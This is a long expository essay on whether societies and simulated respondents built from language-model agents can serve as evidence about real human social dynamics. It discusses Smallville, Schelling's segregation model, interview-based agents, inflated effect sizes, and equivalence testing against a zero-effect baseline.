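# What societies of language-model agents can tell us about real social dynamics

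## What an agent society is and what it is evidence of

An agent society is a group of language-model agents that affect one another over several turns in a shared setting. Each agent combines a large language model, which has learned from a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives, with ordinary code that determines the model's input and what happens to its output. Researchers have used such groups to simulate social networks, markets, epidemics and wars. Each run of a simulation ends in a group outcome, a result that describes the whole population rather than any one agent, such as a level of cooperation or a split into hostile camps.

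If the users of a simulated social network polarize, the result might help explain why people polarize. It might instead show how AI systems behave when they deal mostly with one another. Or it might come from the wording of the instructions and hold only for that wording. The transcripts could look the same in all three cases, so we can't tell which it is by reading them.

### One turn of an agent

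The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as something that acts, observes the effects of its actions and uses that feedback to adapt. It divides a language-model agent into the model and a "harness", the code that assembles prompts, processes answers and keeps track of state. The model retains nothing between calls, so whatever makes an agent the same individual over time is in the harness, and its designers had to choose how to implement it.

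The best-known early example is Smallville, a town of 25 agents that Park, Morris and colleagues described in *Generative Agents* (2023). It looks like the computer game The Sims and ran on the version of ChatGPT then available. One resident, Isabella Rodriguez, works at a café. Her agent starts with a persona, the description of the person it must act as. Isabella's persona is one paragraph about her occupation and relationships, which the code splits into sentences and stores as her first memories. At each time step, the game server sends the agent everything within a fixed visual range, such as a customer studying for a chemistry test or an empty refrigerator. The harness adds these observations, with their times, to a list called the memory stream.

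The list soon outgrows what a prompt can usefully hold, so the harness ranks the memories:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency, importance and relevance are each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Recency is multiplied by 0.995 for every game hour since the agent last retrieved the memory. The harness prompts the language model to rate the memory's importance from 1 to 10; cleaning up a room got a 2 and asking a crush on a date an 8. Relevance is the similarity between the memory and the present situation, which the code computes from numerical representations of the two texts. The highest-ranking memories go into the prompt, along with a summary of the character, the time, the latest observation and a question about what the character would do. The model responds with an action, such as Isabella making espresso for a customer. The harness then prompts the model for the action's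 effect on the coffee machine, and the machine's state changes from "off" to "brewing coffee". Agents nearby receive the new state as an observation, and the loop starts again.

Park and colleagues added two kinds of memory that the model writes. Reflections are general conclusions that the agents drew from recent events two or three times a day. Plans keep behaviour coherent over hours. Without them, an agent would eat lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at one, because the model would choose each action afresh. The language model therefore determines what Isabella does, what she treats as worth remembering and how her coffee machine behaves.

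The researchers gave Isabella the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party and left the agents alone for two game days. The number of agents who knew about the party rose from one to 13 of the 25, and the share of all possible pairs of agents who knew of each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74. Five of the twelve agents who had heard about the party from others came. Of the seven who didn't, three cited other commitments, and four expressed interest when interviewed but had made no plan to go.

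This impressed people because nobody had scripted the invitations. Agents in the same run, however, also walked into shops after closing time, and into an occupied one-person bathroom because the description "dorm bathroom" suggested a room for several people. One agent said her neighbour Adam Smith had written *The Wealth of Nations*. Isabella hardly ever turned down a suggestion, and she gradually took on other agents' interests. Park and colleagues thought this might be an effect of the training that makes chatbots helpful. A sociologist who wanted to learn about invitations from the town would have to ask how much of the result came from that agreeableness.

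### Schelling's model, with and without a language model

Social scientists were drawing conclusions from artificial societies long before language models. In an agent-based model, group outcomes arise from many agents that follow stated rules. *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (Schelling, 1971) is the standard example. It places 138 counters of two kinds at random on a board of 13 rows and 16 columns. A counter is classed as content if at least half of its neighbours on the eight surrounding squares are of its own kind. A discontented counter moves to the nearest empty square where that condition holds, and this continues until every counter is content.

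At the start, the two kinds of counter had, on average, 53% and 46% of neighbours of their own kind. In one final arrangement, these shares were about 83% and 80%, and the proportion of counters with no neighbour of the other kind had risen from about 10% to about 40%. Schelling's rule required far less segregation than this. When he lowered the required share of like neighbours to about a third, only slight segregation followed.

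Schelling's model shows that a mild preference can produce strong separation, but not that such a preference did so in any real city. In one of his variations, each counter wanted three neighbours of its own kind and was indifferent to the other kind, and the board ended up about as segregated as when every counter refused to be outnumbered. Since different motives can produce much the same pattern, we cannot infer the motive from the pattern. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, make the general point that agent-based models give sufficient explanations of a phenomenon, never necessary ones. Schelling had also set aside organized discrimination and the sorting of rich from poor, and he allowed that his own mechanism might rank only third, behind those two. *The Schelling Model* (2012), an online notebook entry, expresses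 great admiration for the model and flatly denies that it has any bearing on how racial segregation in America arose, and these judgments are compatible.

An advantage of Schelling's rules is that anyone can write them down and change them. *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience* (2025) does this for 54 sets of rules, based on the variety in the literature, and finds three classes of behaviour, with zero, one or two abrupt transitions in the overall pattern. Because the rules are explicit, researchers can discover that small differences modellers often leave unmentioned matter.

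A language model can replace some or all of the rules in a simulation. In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026), it takes over only the step that classifies neighbours as similar or not, while the calculation of contentment and the rule for moving stay the same. *SocioVerse2* (2026) goes much further and places language-model households on real census geography. It measures segregation with an index of dissimilarity, which is 0 when two groups have the same distribution across neighbourhoods and 1 when they share none. Between Black and White households, the index ended at 0.78 in the language-model version, while a Schelling-style threshold rule overshot to 0.875 and a utility-based rule reached 0.839. Both rules produced too much segregation between Asian and White households. The language-model households also gave reasons. For example, one White family reported having fewer White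 neighbours than it wanted, which a high safety score partly offset.

This is a real gain in expressiveness. Agents can remember, argue and weigh safety against familiarity, and no programmer has to invent a number for each. *SocioVerse2* presents the stated reasons as an advantage in interpretability over threshold models, and here I<br>

would hesitate. The reason is more text from the same model, and Wu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, object to studies that treat a model's account of its own decisions as evidence about real social dynamics. The closer fit to the census has a similar weakness. Larooij and Törnberg warn that a language model may reproduce events from its training text where the modeller believes that interaction has generated them, and American segregation is hardly an obscure subject. The limits on how often households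 could move, which the designers set, also determined where the process stopped.

A critic can dispute a rule-based agent's threshold because it is a single number, but the corresponding preference in a language model lies somewhere among billions of parameters, and the same prompt can produce different answers on different calls. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) treats the division of behaviour between the model and written rules as a central design question of the field. *Integrating LLM in Agent-Based Social Simulation* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2025) favours hybrids that keep explicit rules wherever a researcher needs to see what caused what.

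### Valid for whom, and for what

External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the setting where it was found. Believability and internal validity are often used as substitutes for it. Believability is whether an observer finds the behaviour plausible. Internal validity is whether an effect inside the simulation comes from the cause the researcher names.

Smallville did well on both. Park and colleagues traced every agent's knowledge of the party to a particular conversation in its memory, which is good evidence that the news spread through conversation. To test believability, they had 100 people rank answers to interview questions, and the full agents ranked above crowdworkers who had written answers in the same roles. The crowdworkers were not experts, but a scale on which software can beat human writers does not measure closeness to human behaviour. Nobody compared how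 the invitation spread with how news spreads in a real town. Li and Tao (2026) warn in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* that a simulation may be "internally consistent" yet "externally misleading".

External validity is always relative to a target population, the people or AI systems we want to learn about from the simulation. The target is usually people and their institutions. It can also be an AI population already in use, such as the agents that post on Moltbook, a social network for AI systems. In that case the simulated agents can run on the same model as the real ones, and we no longer need the doubtful inference from software to humans, though the prompts, tools and stakes still have to match. Future AI populations are a harder target because they will run on models that do not exist yet, so there is nothing to compare the simulation with.

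Whether a feature of a simulation is a flaw can depend on what the simulation is meant to represent. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) uses a variant of Schelling's model to study the society of agents in its own right, and leaves a parallel experiment with human participants to future work. All the agents within a simulation were alike, whereas human populations are varied, as the paper's limitations section notes. That uniformity would be realistic if the simulation were meant to represent a company's thousand copies of one model.

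The standard a simulation must meet also depends on how its result will be used. A simulation that only suggests hypotheses can be wrong fairly often, because a later study with people will catch the errors. To explain a mechanism, a researcher must know which part of the simulation produced the outcome, but realism matters less. Schelling's counters, for example, did not resemble real people. Forecasting the effect of an intervention is the most demanding use, because the size of the effect has to be right under conditions that have not yet occurred. Wu and colleagues would limit the method mainly to explanation and hypotheses. They argue that many supposed predictions concern past events that may already be in the model's training data.

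### What a conclusion about people needs

Drawing a conclusion about human society from a simulated outcome requires several assumptions. One is that individual agents respond to their situation roughly as people would. The resemblance can be looser than this suggests. Wu and colleagues point out that crude individual rules often produce realistic collective patterns, as when three simple rules make simulated birds flock.

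The agents must also differ enough from one another. Mark Granovetter's 1978 threshold model shows why an accurate average is not sufficient. In his example, a hundred people are gathered in a square. One will riot unprompted, one will join once one other person is rioting, one needs two others, and so on up to ninety-nine. Everyone ends up rioting. If the person who needs one other rioter instead needs two, only one person riots, even though the average threshold has barely changed.

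The designer also decides how agents interact, including who hears whom, in what order, and how an exchange changes what an agent later does. How each of these works among people is an empirical question. The environment raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Li and Tao argue that the same population can behave quite differently under another recommendation algorithm, voting rule or enforcement regime. An intervention such as slowing the spread of misinformation works by changing what people see. A simulation made only of agents exchanging messages has no environment in which to make that change, so the designer writes the intervention into the prompt as an instruction, and may then miss a real effect or produce a spurious one.

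The last link is a comparison with data from the target population. Until that comparison is made, the other links are assumptions. A match supports them, but as in Schelling's example, two different motives can produce the same group pattern, so the match doesn't show that the simulation produced the pattern the way people do. How strong each link must be depends on the use, and a forecast needs nearly all of them to be strong.

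In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) aim for simulations whose data researchers could use as if it came from human subjects. They name five obstacles: too little diversity, bias about particular groups, a tendency to please the user, human-like answers produced by non-human processes, and failure in unfamiliar contexts. They think all five can be overcome, note that most studies have tried only a few of the available improvements, and already recommend the method for pilot and exploratory work. Taillandier and colleagues are more worried but also recommend exploration over confirmation, so the two groups disagree less about present practice than their titles suggest.

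The disagreement is wider over what progress would look like. Among the strongest results that Anthis and colleagues cite, GPT-4 predicted most of the variation in treatment effects across 70 experiments, and 1,052 simulated individuals, each built from an interview with a real person, predicted those people's survey answers. These results test simulated respondents, which are language models that answer once as a described person would, with no interaction. Such tests bear on the first link and partly on the second. Li and Tao's objection concerns interaction and environment, so a more accurate respondent would not resolve it.

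## Simulated respondents and the results of human experiments

The 70 experiments come from an archive that Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues built for *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, published in *Nature* in 2026. All were survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. The original researchers had preregistered each one, recording the design and planned analysis before collecting data. The archive covers 119,330 participants and 469 experimental effects. The paper provides the strongest evidence so far that a language model can predict how people respond to an experiment.

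### From simulated answers to a treatment effect

An effect in such an experiment is a difference between two averages. Suppose half the participants read a message about a vaccine, the other half read nothing, and everyone then rates from 1 to 7 how likely they are to get vaccinated. If the average is 4.3 among those who read the message and 4.1 among the rest, the effect is 0.2 points. To simulate such an experiment, the researchers gave GPT-4 a description of an American, the text shown to participants in one condition, and the survey question, and asked how that person would answer. They repeated this with descriptions of a representative range of people in each condition and compared the answers across conditions.

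Subtracting one group's average from the other's cancels any error the two groups share. If the simulated respondents are all half a point too favorable to vaccines, whether or not they saw the message, the estimated effect is still right. A simulation can therefore predict how a message would change Americans' opinions even if it misjudges what those opinions are. The reverse is also possible, so a close match with an opinion poll doesn't show that a simulation can predict the effect of a message.

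GPT-4's predicted effects correlated strongly with the measured ones, and its accuracy was similar to that of pooled human forecasts. The correlation is 0.81 in the data released with the article, across the 156 comparisons for which the original researchers had a hypothesis (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026, *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*). It remained high for the many studies that became public only after GPT-4's training data ended, which suggests that the model had not simply read the results. Predictions from prominent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, also correlated strongly with the measured effects.

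Correlations were lower in a second archive, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. The archive contained 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which test many interventions on the same outcome. A plausible reason for the lower correlations is that the interventions in a megastudy share a goal and may differ only slightly in their effects, which would make them hard for anyone to rank.

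Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary on the study that GPT-4's predictions and human forecasts were more accurate combined than either was alone. The model and the forecasters must therefore make partly different mistakes. He also notes that accuracy was somewhat higher for white and Republican samples, and that the evidence comes from text-based surveys in one country.

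### The right order and the wrong size

GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Such predictions can still correlate strongly with the real effects, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. Suppose three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 points, and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6. The correlation is 1, and a campaigner could use the predictions to pick the best message. But the model's errors are 1, 2 and 3 points, as large as if it had predicted no effect for every message.

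Shao and colleagues calculated that GPT-4's predictions of treatment effects had a mean squared error only 10% lower than predicting no effect for every treatment. When they rescaled the predictions for each study by a factor estimated from the other studies, the reduction rose to 66%. The predictions contained a lot of information about which treatments work better, but the researchers needed human results from similar experiments to turn them into usable estimates of effect size.

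Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, found the same combination in another kind of study. *Nature Computational Science* published the work in August 2025. They used GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 to rerun 156 experiments from psychology and management journals in which participants read about a situation and report their reaction. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, which are differences between conditions across all participants. Their effects were often larger than the human ones, and many were significant where the human study had found no significant effect.

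Inflated effects can produce such false alarms by themselves. With 200 people in each of two groups, the test statistic is 10 times the effect in standard deviations, and by convention anything beyond 1.96 is significant. An effect of 0.1 gives a statistic of 1.0, which is not significant. If a simulation with equally many respondents doubles the effect, the statistic rises to 2.0 and the difference becomes significant. The human null result might also be a miss, since a study of that size can't reliably detect a real effect of 0.1. In both cases, a significant result among simulated respondents is weak evidence that a human study of the same size would find one.

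Inflated effect sizes also make simulated respondents unreliable for planning experiments, which is one of the uses researchers most want them for. The number of participants needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a researcher who relies on an estimate twice the true size will recruit only a quarter of the people needed. Cui and colleagues recommend using simulation for pilot testing and quick checks of hypotheses, alongside studies with people. Such a pilot is safer for choosing which of ten messages to test than for deciding how many people to test them on.

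The models reproduced interactions less often, in 46% to 63% of cases. An interaction is an effect that depends on something else, as when a message persuades Democrats but not Republicans. The gap was wider in *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024), which tested 133 published findings, mostly about media effects. Simulated participants reproduced 84 of 111 main effects but only 6 of 22 interactions. Part of the gap may come from the human studies, since interactions need larger samples and often fail to replicate among people too. The gap still matters for agent societies, where much depends on who responds to whom.

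Larger models are better at reproducing the direction of experimental effects. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) covers nine laboratory experiments in operations management, the study of how firms manage things like stock and queues. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters replicated three of them, and the 72-billion-parameter version replicated seven. Nearly all the models failed to replicate at least one experiment, most often one about how waiting times affect what customers buy.

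A model can also predict direction without simulated respondents. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) took 1,261 conclusions from 276 field experiments in economics, which test interventions in real settings such as workplaces and schools. They removed any numbers from the conclusions, so that "increases income by 30%" became "increases income". They then described each experiment to a GPT model and asked it to choose between the true conclusion, its reverse and a statement that there was no relationship. It chose correctly 78% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. When they repeated the questions, the model was right almost every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong almost every time on 18%. Many of the failures concerned ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

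This result makes the others harder to interpret. If a model can forecast an experiment from a description of its design, then correct predictions from simulated respondents could come from general knowledge about which interventions tend to work, rather than from anything resembling a person's reaction. The difference hardly matters to someone choosing between messages, but it matters a good deal to someone who wants the respondents to interact in a simulated society, because the general knowledge may not extend to situations that no experimenter has studied.

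### Agents built from interviews

Most of these simulations used invented respondents with a few stated traits. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) instead simulated 1,052 real Americans. Each participant talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which followed a script from an existing sociological project and asked its own follow-up questions. The script ranged from participants' life stories to their views on race and policing, and the transcripts averaged 6,491 words. To simulate a participant, the researchers put that person's entire transcript into the prompt and instructed the model to imitate them.

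Participants and agents then completed the same tasks. These included a personality test, five economic games, five experiments and 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of American attitudes and behaviour. Two weeks later, the participants repeated the tasks.

Participants took the survey twice because people don't always answer the same question the same way. They repeated their original answers 81% of the time. The agents matched those answers 69% of the time, compared with 27% for random guessing. Normalized accuracy is the agent's rate divided by the person's own, so it is higher than the share of questions the agents got right. It averaged 0.85. Agents that received only a participant's age, gender, race and political ideology had a normalized accuracy of 0.71, or roughly 58% before the division, so using the interview instead raised the match rate by about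 11 percentage points.

Normalized accuracy can also exceed 1. Someone who says yes to a question 80% of the time will agree with their own earlier answer with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. An agent that always says yes will match that person 80% of the time, for a normalized accuracy of about 1.18. The measure treats all errors alike. If a person's inconsistencies are close to random and an agent's errors all lean the same way, the two could have equal error rates but very different consequences.

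In November 2026, Park and colleagues revised the preprint, adding results from Claude Opus 5.5. When the prompt combined a participant's interview with their answers to other survey questions, the agents matched 72.8% of survey answers, compared with 79.5% for the participants themselves. Agents given only the interview were 69.4% accurate, and still 67.1% accurate after 80% of the interview was removed. In the interviews, participants directly stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it for about another four in ten.

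The revision also compared each agent with a generic one whose prompt had no information about the participant. Agents built from demographic traits agreed with the generic agent 75% of the time and with the person only 61% of the time. Agents given the interview and survey answers agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the generic agent 64% of the time. This is good evidence that detailed self-reports make an agent more individual than a stereotype. Other reports on simulations of particular people, which researchers call "digital twins", are less favorable. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) identifies five systematic distortions in them, and Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reported on a study in which the twins did not yet replicate the views of the people they simulated.

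The interview agents did worse on the economic games, which participants played for real money. These included the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum of money to share with another, and the public goods game, in which players decide how much to put into a common pot. In the 2024 version, agents based on interviews were not significantly more accurate than agents based on demographic traits. In the revision, which puts every choice on a scale from 0 to 1, participants' choices differed from their own choices two weeks later by 0.21 on average. The interview agents' predictions were off by 0.28, the same error as predicting the average choice for everyone.

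Park and colleagues attribute this to what they call hyper-rationality, the agents' tendency to choose whatever earns the most money. They suggest that an interview may reveal the values people express but not how they act on those values when money or reputation is at stake. For example, someone can praise generosity throughout a two-hour interview and still keep most of the money in a game. The games are the tasks closest to what happens in an agent society, because one player's choice affects another's earnings.

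### Why effects come out too large

The interview study includes only five experiments, but it shows that simulated and human effect sizes can correlate highly even when the simulated effects are much too large. In the 2024 version, the interview agents reproduced the four effects that were significant among the participants and, like the participants, showed no significant effect in the fifth. Effect sizes correlated at 0.98. However, one human effect was 9.45 standard deviations, more than ten times any other, and with five data points an outlier like that largely determines the correlation. Across the other four experiments, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.75. The order of those four effects was still nearly right, but the simulated effects were two to nine times as large as the human ones. In the worst case, an effect of 0.33 became 2.97.

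In the revised analysis, the human effects range from 0.04 to 0.90, with no such outlier. The correlation for the agents with both interviews and surveys is 0.92, and they overestimate effects by a median factor of 4.9, compared with 8.2 for demographic agents.

These effect sizes are differences between averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers, so they are inflated if the difference is too large or the answers vary too little. On the survey questions, the demographic agents' answers did vary too little, with a standard deviation 0.70 times the human one. If the same was true in the experiments, it would multiply effect sizes by 1/0.70, or about 1.4. That leaves most of the 8.2 unexplained, so the agents must also have reacted too strongly to the treatments. This is unsurprising, because the prompt contains little besides a persona, the experimental text and a question, whereas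 a human participant brings a lifetime of other experience to the same text and may not read it carefully.

The size of the error depends on the model. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, used data from 522 people who had rated the accuracy of political headlines, some of which carried an AI-generated credibility label. For each human rating, the researchers prompted three models with the participant's political affiliation and other available traits, the headline and any label. They ran the same statistical analysis on the human and simulated ratings.

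Among people, the labels accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in ratings that other factors in the analysis left unexplained. The figure was 0.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 0.1% for Google's Gemma 2 and 16.8% for Meta's small Llama 3.2. This measure grows roughly with the square of an effect, so the effect in Llama was about eight times too strong. The effect went in the right direction in all three models, and in GPT-5.2 its size was also close to the human one. The labels affected liberal, moderate and conservative people slightly differently. GPT-5.2 showed almost none of this difference, while in Gemma the difference accounted for about four times as large a share of the variation as it did among people.

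One experiment cannot show that newer models no longer have the problem, and Claude Opus 5.5's results in the five experiments suggest that they still do. No single correction works for every model. Dividing by two would have improved GPT-4's results in the large archive, corrected Llama's too little and made Gemma's worse.

Training on human data is a more promising remedy. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million individual responses from 210 experiments, and predictions improved even for studies entirely absent from the training set. Park and colleagues trained an open-weight model on their participants' responses. Across eight measures of distortion, including effect-size inflation, the trained model closed a median of 69% of the gap between the demographic agents and the participants, compared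 with 53.5% for Claude with the full interviews and surveys in its prompt. In the economic games, however, the trained model made the same choice for nearly every participant.

### From single answers to groups

All these respondents answer alone. In an agent society, agents read each other's answers, so an error in one agent's response changes what the next agent responds to.

Suppose each person who believes a rumour convinces 0.6 other people on average. One believer leads to 0.6 more, who lead to 0.36 more, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 believers before the rumour dies out. If a simulation doubles everyone's persuasiveness, each believer convinces 1.2 others, and the rumour can spread until it runs out of people to convince. A second rumour, whose believers each convince 0.3 people in reality and 0.6 in the simulation, dies out in both. The simulation ranks the two rumours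 correctly and inflates individual effects no more than GPT-4 did in the archive, but it wrongly predicts that the first rumour will spread widely.

Feedback could also make the group outcome more accurate than the individual answers, since exaggerated responses might cancel if people correct one another. Which effect occurs depends on how people interact, so testing respondents in isolation can't show it.

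Another difficulty is that agents can all share the same error. Much of the inconsistency in a thousand people's answers averages out, but if a thousand agents run on the same model and it makes all of them a little too responsive to money, adding more agents doesn't help. An accuracy score averaged over individuals doesn't distinguish this shared error from individual inconsistency.

Accuracy about each person does not guarantee an accurate population either, as Park and colleagues point out, partly because the agents' answers vary too little and partly because they are too strongly correlated. Among the human participants, attitudes had an average correlation of 0.26 with political ideology. The correlation was 0.57 for demographic agents and 0.38 for agents given both interviews and surveys. Even among the better agents, then, opinions follow political ideology more closely than in the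 real population. If those agents then divided into two political camps, part of the division would have existed before they interacted.

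## What a match with human data shows

If a statistical test finds no significant difference between the effects in a simulated experiment and a human one, that doesn't establish that the simulation matches people. The test would give the same result if the human study were too small to reveal a large difference. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, describe inferring no difference from a non-significant result as one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science, and recommend an equivalence test instead.

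An equivalence test starts with a margin, the largest difference that would not matter for the purpose at hand. The researcher has to choose it before seeing the results. The researcher then runs two tests, one to rule out that the simulated effect exceeds the human effect by more than the margin, and one to rule out that it falls short by more than the margin. If both succeed at the 5% level, the researcher declares the effects equivalent. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

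Suppose the margin is 0.10 standard deviations and the simulated effect is 0.04 larger than the human one. If that difference has a standard error of 0.03, its interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.09 and the simulation passes. If noisier data raise the standard error to 0.06, the interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.14, and the simulation fails because the interval extends beyond the margin.

### A prediction of no effect

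The test still has a weakness, which Shao and colleagues identified. A prediction of no effect for every treatment, which they call the zero reference, often passes it too. The error of this prediction is the human effect with the sign reversed, so anyone can check whether it passes before running a simulation. Let b be the human study's estimate of the effect, E the simulated effect minus the human one, and SE the standard error of each.

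The zero reference passes if |b| + 1.645 × SE(b) < margin.

The simulation passes if |E| + 1.645 × SE(E) < margin.

Multiplying a standard error by 1.645 gives half the width of a 90% interval. If the simulation and the zero reference both pass, the simulation's effect is close to the human one, but a simulation whose agents ignored the treatment could easily have passed too. The simulation's pass is more informative when the zero reference fails.

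Even then, the result may be luck. In one of Shao and colleagues' examples, the human effect is 0.118 with a standard error of 0.05, and the margin is 0.20. The zero reference narrowly fails, because 0.118 + 1.645 × 0.05 = 0.20025. The researchers plan a simulation large enough to give E a standard error of 0.051. Since 1.645 × 0.051 is about 0.084, the simulation passes if its effect is within 0.116 of the human one, or between about 0.002 and 0.234.

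Suppose the simulated agents don't respond to the treatment, so their true effect is zero. The estimated effect still varies by chance, with a standard error of √(0.051² − 0.05²), or about 0.010. In 43% of runs it exceeds 0.002, and the simulation appears to beat the zero reference even though the two differ only by random noise. With a stricter margin of 0.185, the estimate would have to exceed 0.017, which would happen less than 5% of the time.

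Shao and colleagues applied the same check to GPT-4's predictions for 156 comparisons from the archive of 70 survey experiments, with a margin of 0.20 standard deviations.

| | Zero reference passes | Zero reference fails |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 passes | 42 | 16 |
| GPT-4 fails | 30 | 68 |

GPT-4 passed on 58 comparisons. An unresponsive simulation with the same random noise would be expected to pass on 61.4, so the number of passes is no evidence that GPT-4 responded to the treatments. The 16 passes where the zero reference failed are good evidence that it did respond, because an unresponsive simulation would be expected to achieve only 1.58 such passes.

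Some overlap with the zero reference is unavoidable because many human effects are small. A simulation that reproduced every human estimate, except for random noise like GPT-4's, would share about half its passes with the zero reference. GPT-4 shared 72%, partly because its effects were inflated. In a comparison between independent samples, a simulation can pass where the zero reference fails only if its error is smaller than the human effect, so one that doubles the effect cannot. When Shao and colleagues rescaled the predictions, the informative passes rose from 16 to 22.

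This reanalysis is exploratory, because they did it after seeing the results of their own experiments and chose the margin for this archive, but the excess over chance held in every variant they tried. The reanalysis doesn't affect the correlation of 0.81, because the zero reference makes the same prediction for every treatment and so can't rank them.

Other common measures of success need the same baseline. Predicting "not significant" every time would match the human result on 93 of the 156 comparisons. GPT-4 matched it on 91 or 110, depending on how one calculates the standard errors of its predictions.

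### Matching the outcome that barely moved

In a preregistered study, Shao and colleagues reconstructed two experiments on climate change. In one, some of the 4,003 American participants read that 79% of their compatriots want the country's people to do something about global warming. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 a persona containing each participant's answers from before the treatment and had it answer the later questions both with and without the message.

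The message hardly changed people's intentions to express their views in public. The human effect was 0.007 standard deviations and Sonnet's was 0.028, so the two were comfortably equivalent at the registered margin of 0.10. But the zero reference, which assumes no effect, would have passed with a margin of only 0.053. Two smaller models, Qwen and Gemma, also passed, though their effects were slightly negative. Across both experiments, Sonnet passed three of the four equivalence tests on intentions, and the zero reference passed all four.

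The message did change people's beliefs about what other Americans think and do. An index of those beliefs rose by 0.351 standard deviations among the human participants and by 0.065 in the simulation, less than a fifth as much. The zero reference would fail on this outcome at any margin below about 0.40, so the outcome could distinguish a good simulation from an unresponsive one.

The more people had underestimated public support, the more they revised their beliefs upwards, and Sonnet's simulated respondents did the same to nearly the same degree (the slopes were −0.182 for people and −0.162 for Sonnet). Since the personas started from the participants' own misperceptions, most of the shortfall must come from a general upward shift that people made largely regardless of how wrong they had been.

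Shao and colleagues singled out the belief result after inspecting the data, but the gap is far too large to be sampling error, and all five models that answered these questions fell short of the human change. The simulated respondents in the previous section overreacted, so the errors do not always go in the same direction. In a simulated society where opinions spread because people learn what others think, a model that reacts this weakly could stop a cascade that would occur among humans, and its excellent match on intentions would not reveal the problem.

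### Why more agents don't help

Simulated participants are cheap, so an obvious response to an uncertain comparison is to run more of them. When the human and simulated samples are independent, the standard error of the difference between their effects is

SE(E) = √(SE(simulated effect)² + SE(human effect)²)

Adding agents reduces the simulation's sampling error but not the human data's. Even with infinitely many agents, no simulation can pass at a margin below 1.645 times the human standard error, a limit Shao and colleagues call the precision floor.

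The precision floor is a particular problem for experiments on groups. Shao and colleagues simulated an experiment in which the five members of each group held different facts about a decision and could identify the best option only by pooling them. The human experiment compared 70 groups that had no facilitator with 70 facilitated by a language model. The facilitator raised the number of facts mentioned by 2.9, with a standard error of 0.81. The precision floor is therefore 1.645 × 0.81 = 1.33 facts, almost half the effect.

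With Sonnet playing all five members, the facilitator added 1.02 facts, an estimate from 77 simulated groups with a standard error of about 0.26. That was 1.88 fewer than in the human groups, with a 95% margin of error of 1.67. Four times as many simulated groups would have reduced that margin to 1.61, and an unlimited number to 1.59. The remaining 1.59 comes from uncertainty in the human estimate, and four times as many human groups would have halved it.

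For ordinary experiments with two equal groups, the human study needs about 540 people per group before any independent simulation can pass at a margin of 0.10 standard deviations, and 136 per group at a margin of 0.20. In the archive of 70 experiments, 63% of the comparisons were too imprecise for any independent simulation to pass at the 0.10 margin.

The group simulation had another problem that more runs wouldn't have solved. Without a facilitator, Sonnet's groups already mentioned 27.24 of the 30 facts, so facilitation could have added at most 2.76, which is less than the human effect of 2.9.

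The other problem was counting the facts, which the researchers had GPT-4o do. A human coder who checked 15 of the groups found almost the same number overall. But in the five groups played by a Mistral model, GPT-4o had counted too many facts without the facilitator and too few with it. These errors nearly cancelled in the total, but they shifted the difference between the two conditions by 1.17 facts. Five groups are too few to estimate that error well, but they are enough to show that good overall agreement doesn't validate a measured effect.

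### From a match to a substitute

A simulation is most useful where nobody has human data, so researchers whose simulation matches human data in one setting want to rely on it in others. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) argue in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that such a match can't justify using the simulation elsewhere for confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis and reports an estimate with statistical guarantees. Simply replacing people with a model would require two conditions.

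The first requirement, "no training leakage", comes from *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2025). If the model's training data include the situations used to test it but not the ones a researcher wants to study next, its success on the test overstates how well it will do on those.

The second condition is that replacing human answers with simulated ones must not change the averages used to calculate the result. High accuracy doesn't ensure this. Suppose a model predicts donations one dollar too high for Democrats and one dollar too low for Republicans. With equal numbers of each, its overall average is right, but its estimate of the difference between the parties is off by two dollars. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which 90% of a model's labels were correct, yet the resulting estimate was biased by roughly 30% and the 95% confidence intervals contained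 the true value only about 40% of the time. To show that the condition holds, a researcher would need the human answers that the simulation was supposed to replace.

*LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence* argues that the same outcomes in an agent society can come from patterns the model absorbed in training, from agents doing what the prompt implies, or from interaction between the agents. Predictive accuracy can't show which of these produced the outcomes, and only the last would be evidence about social dynamics.

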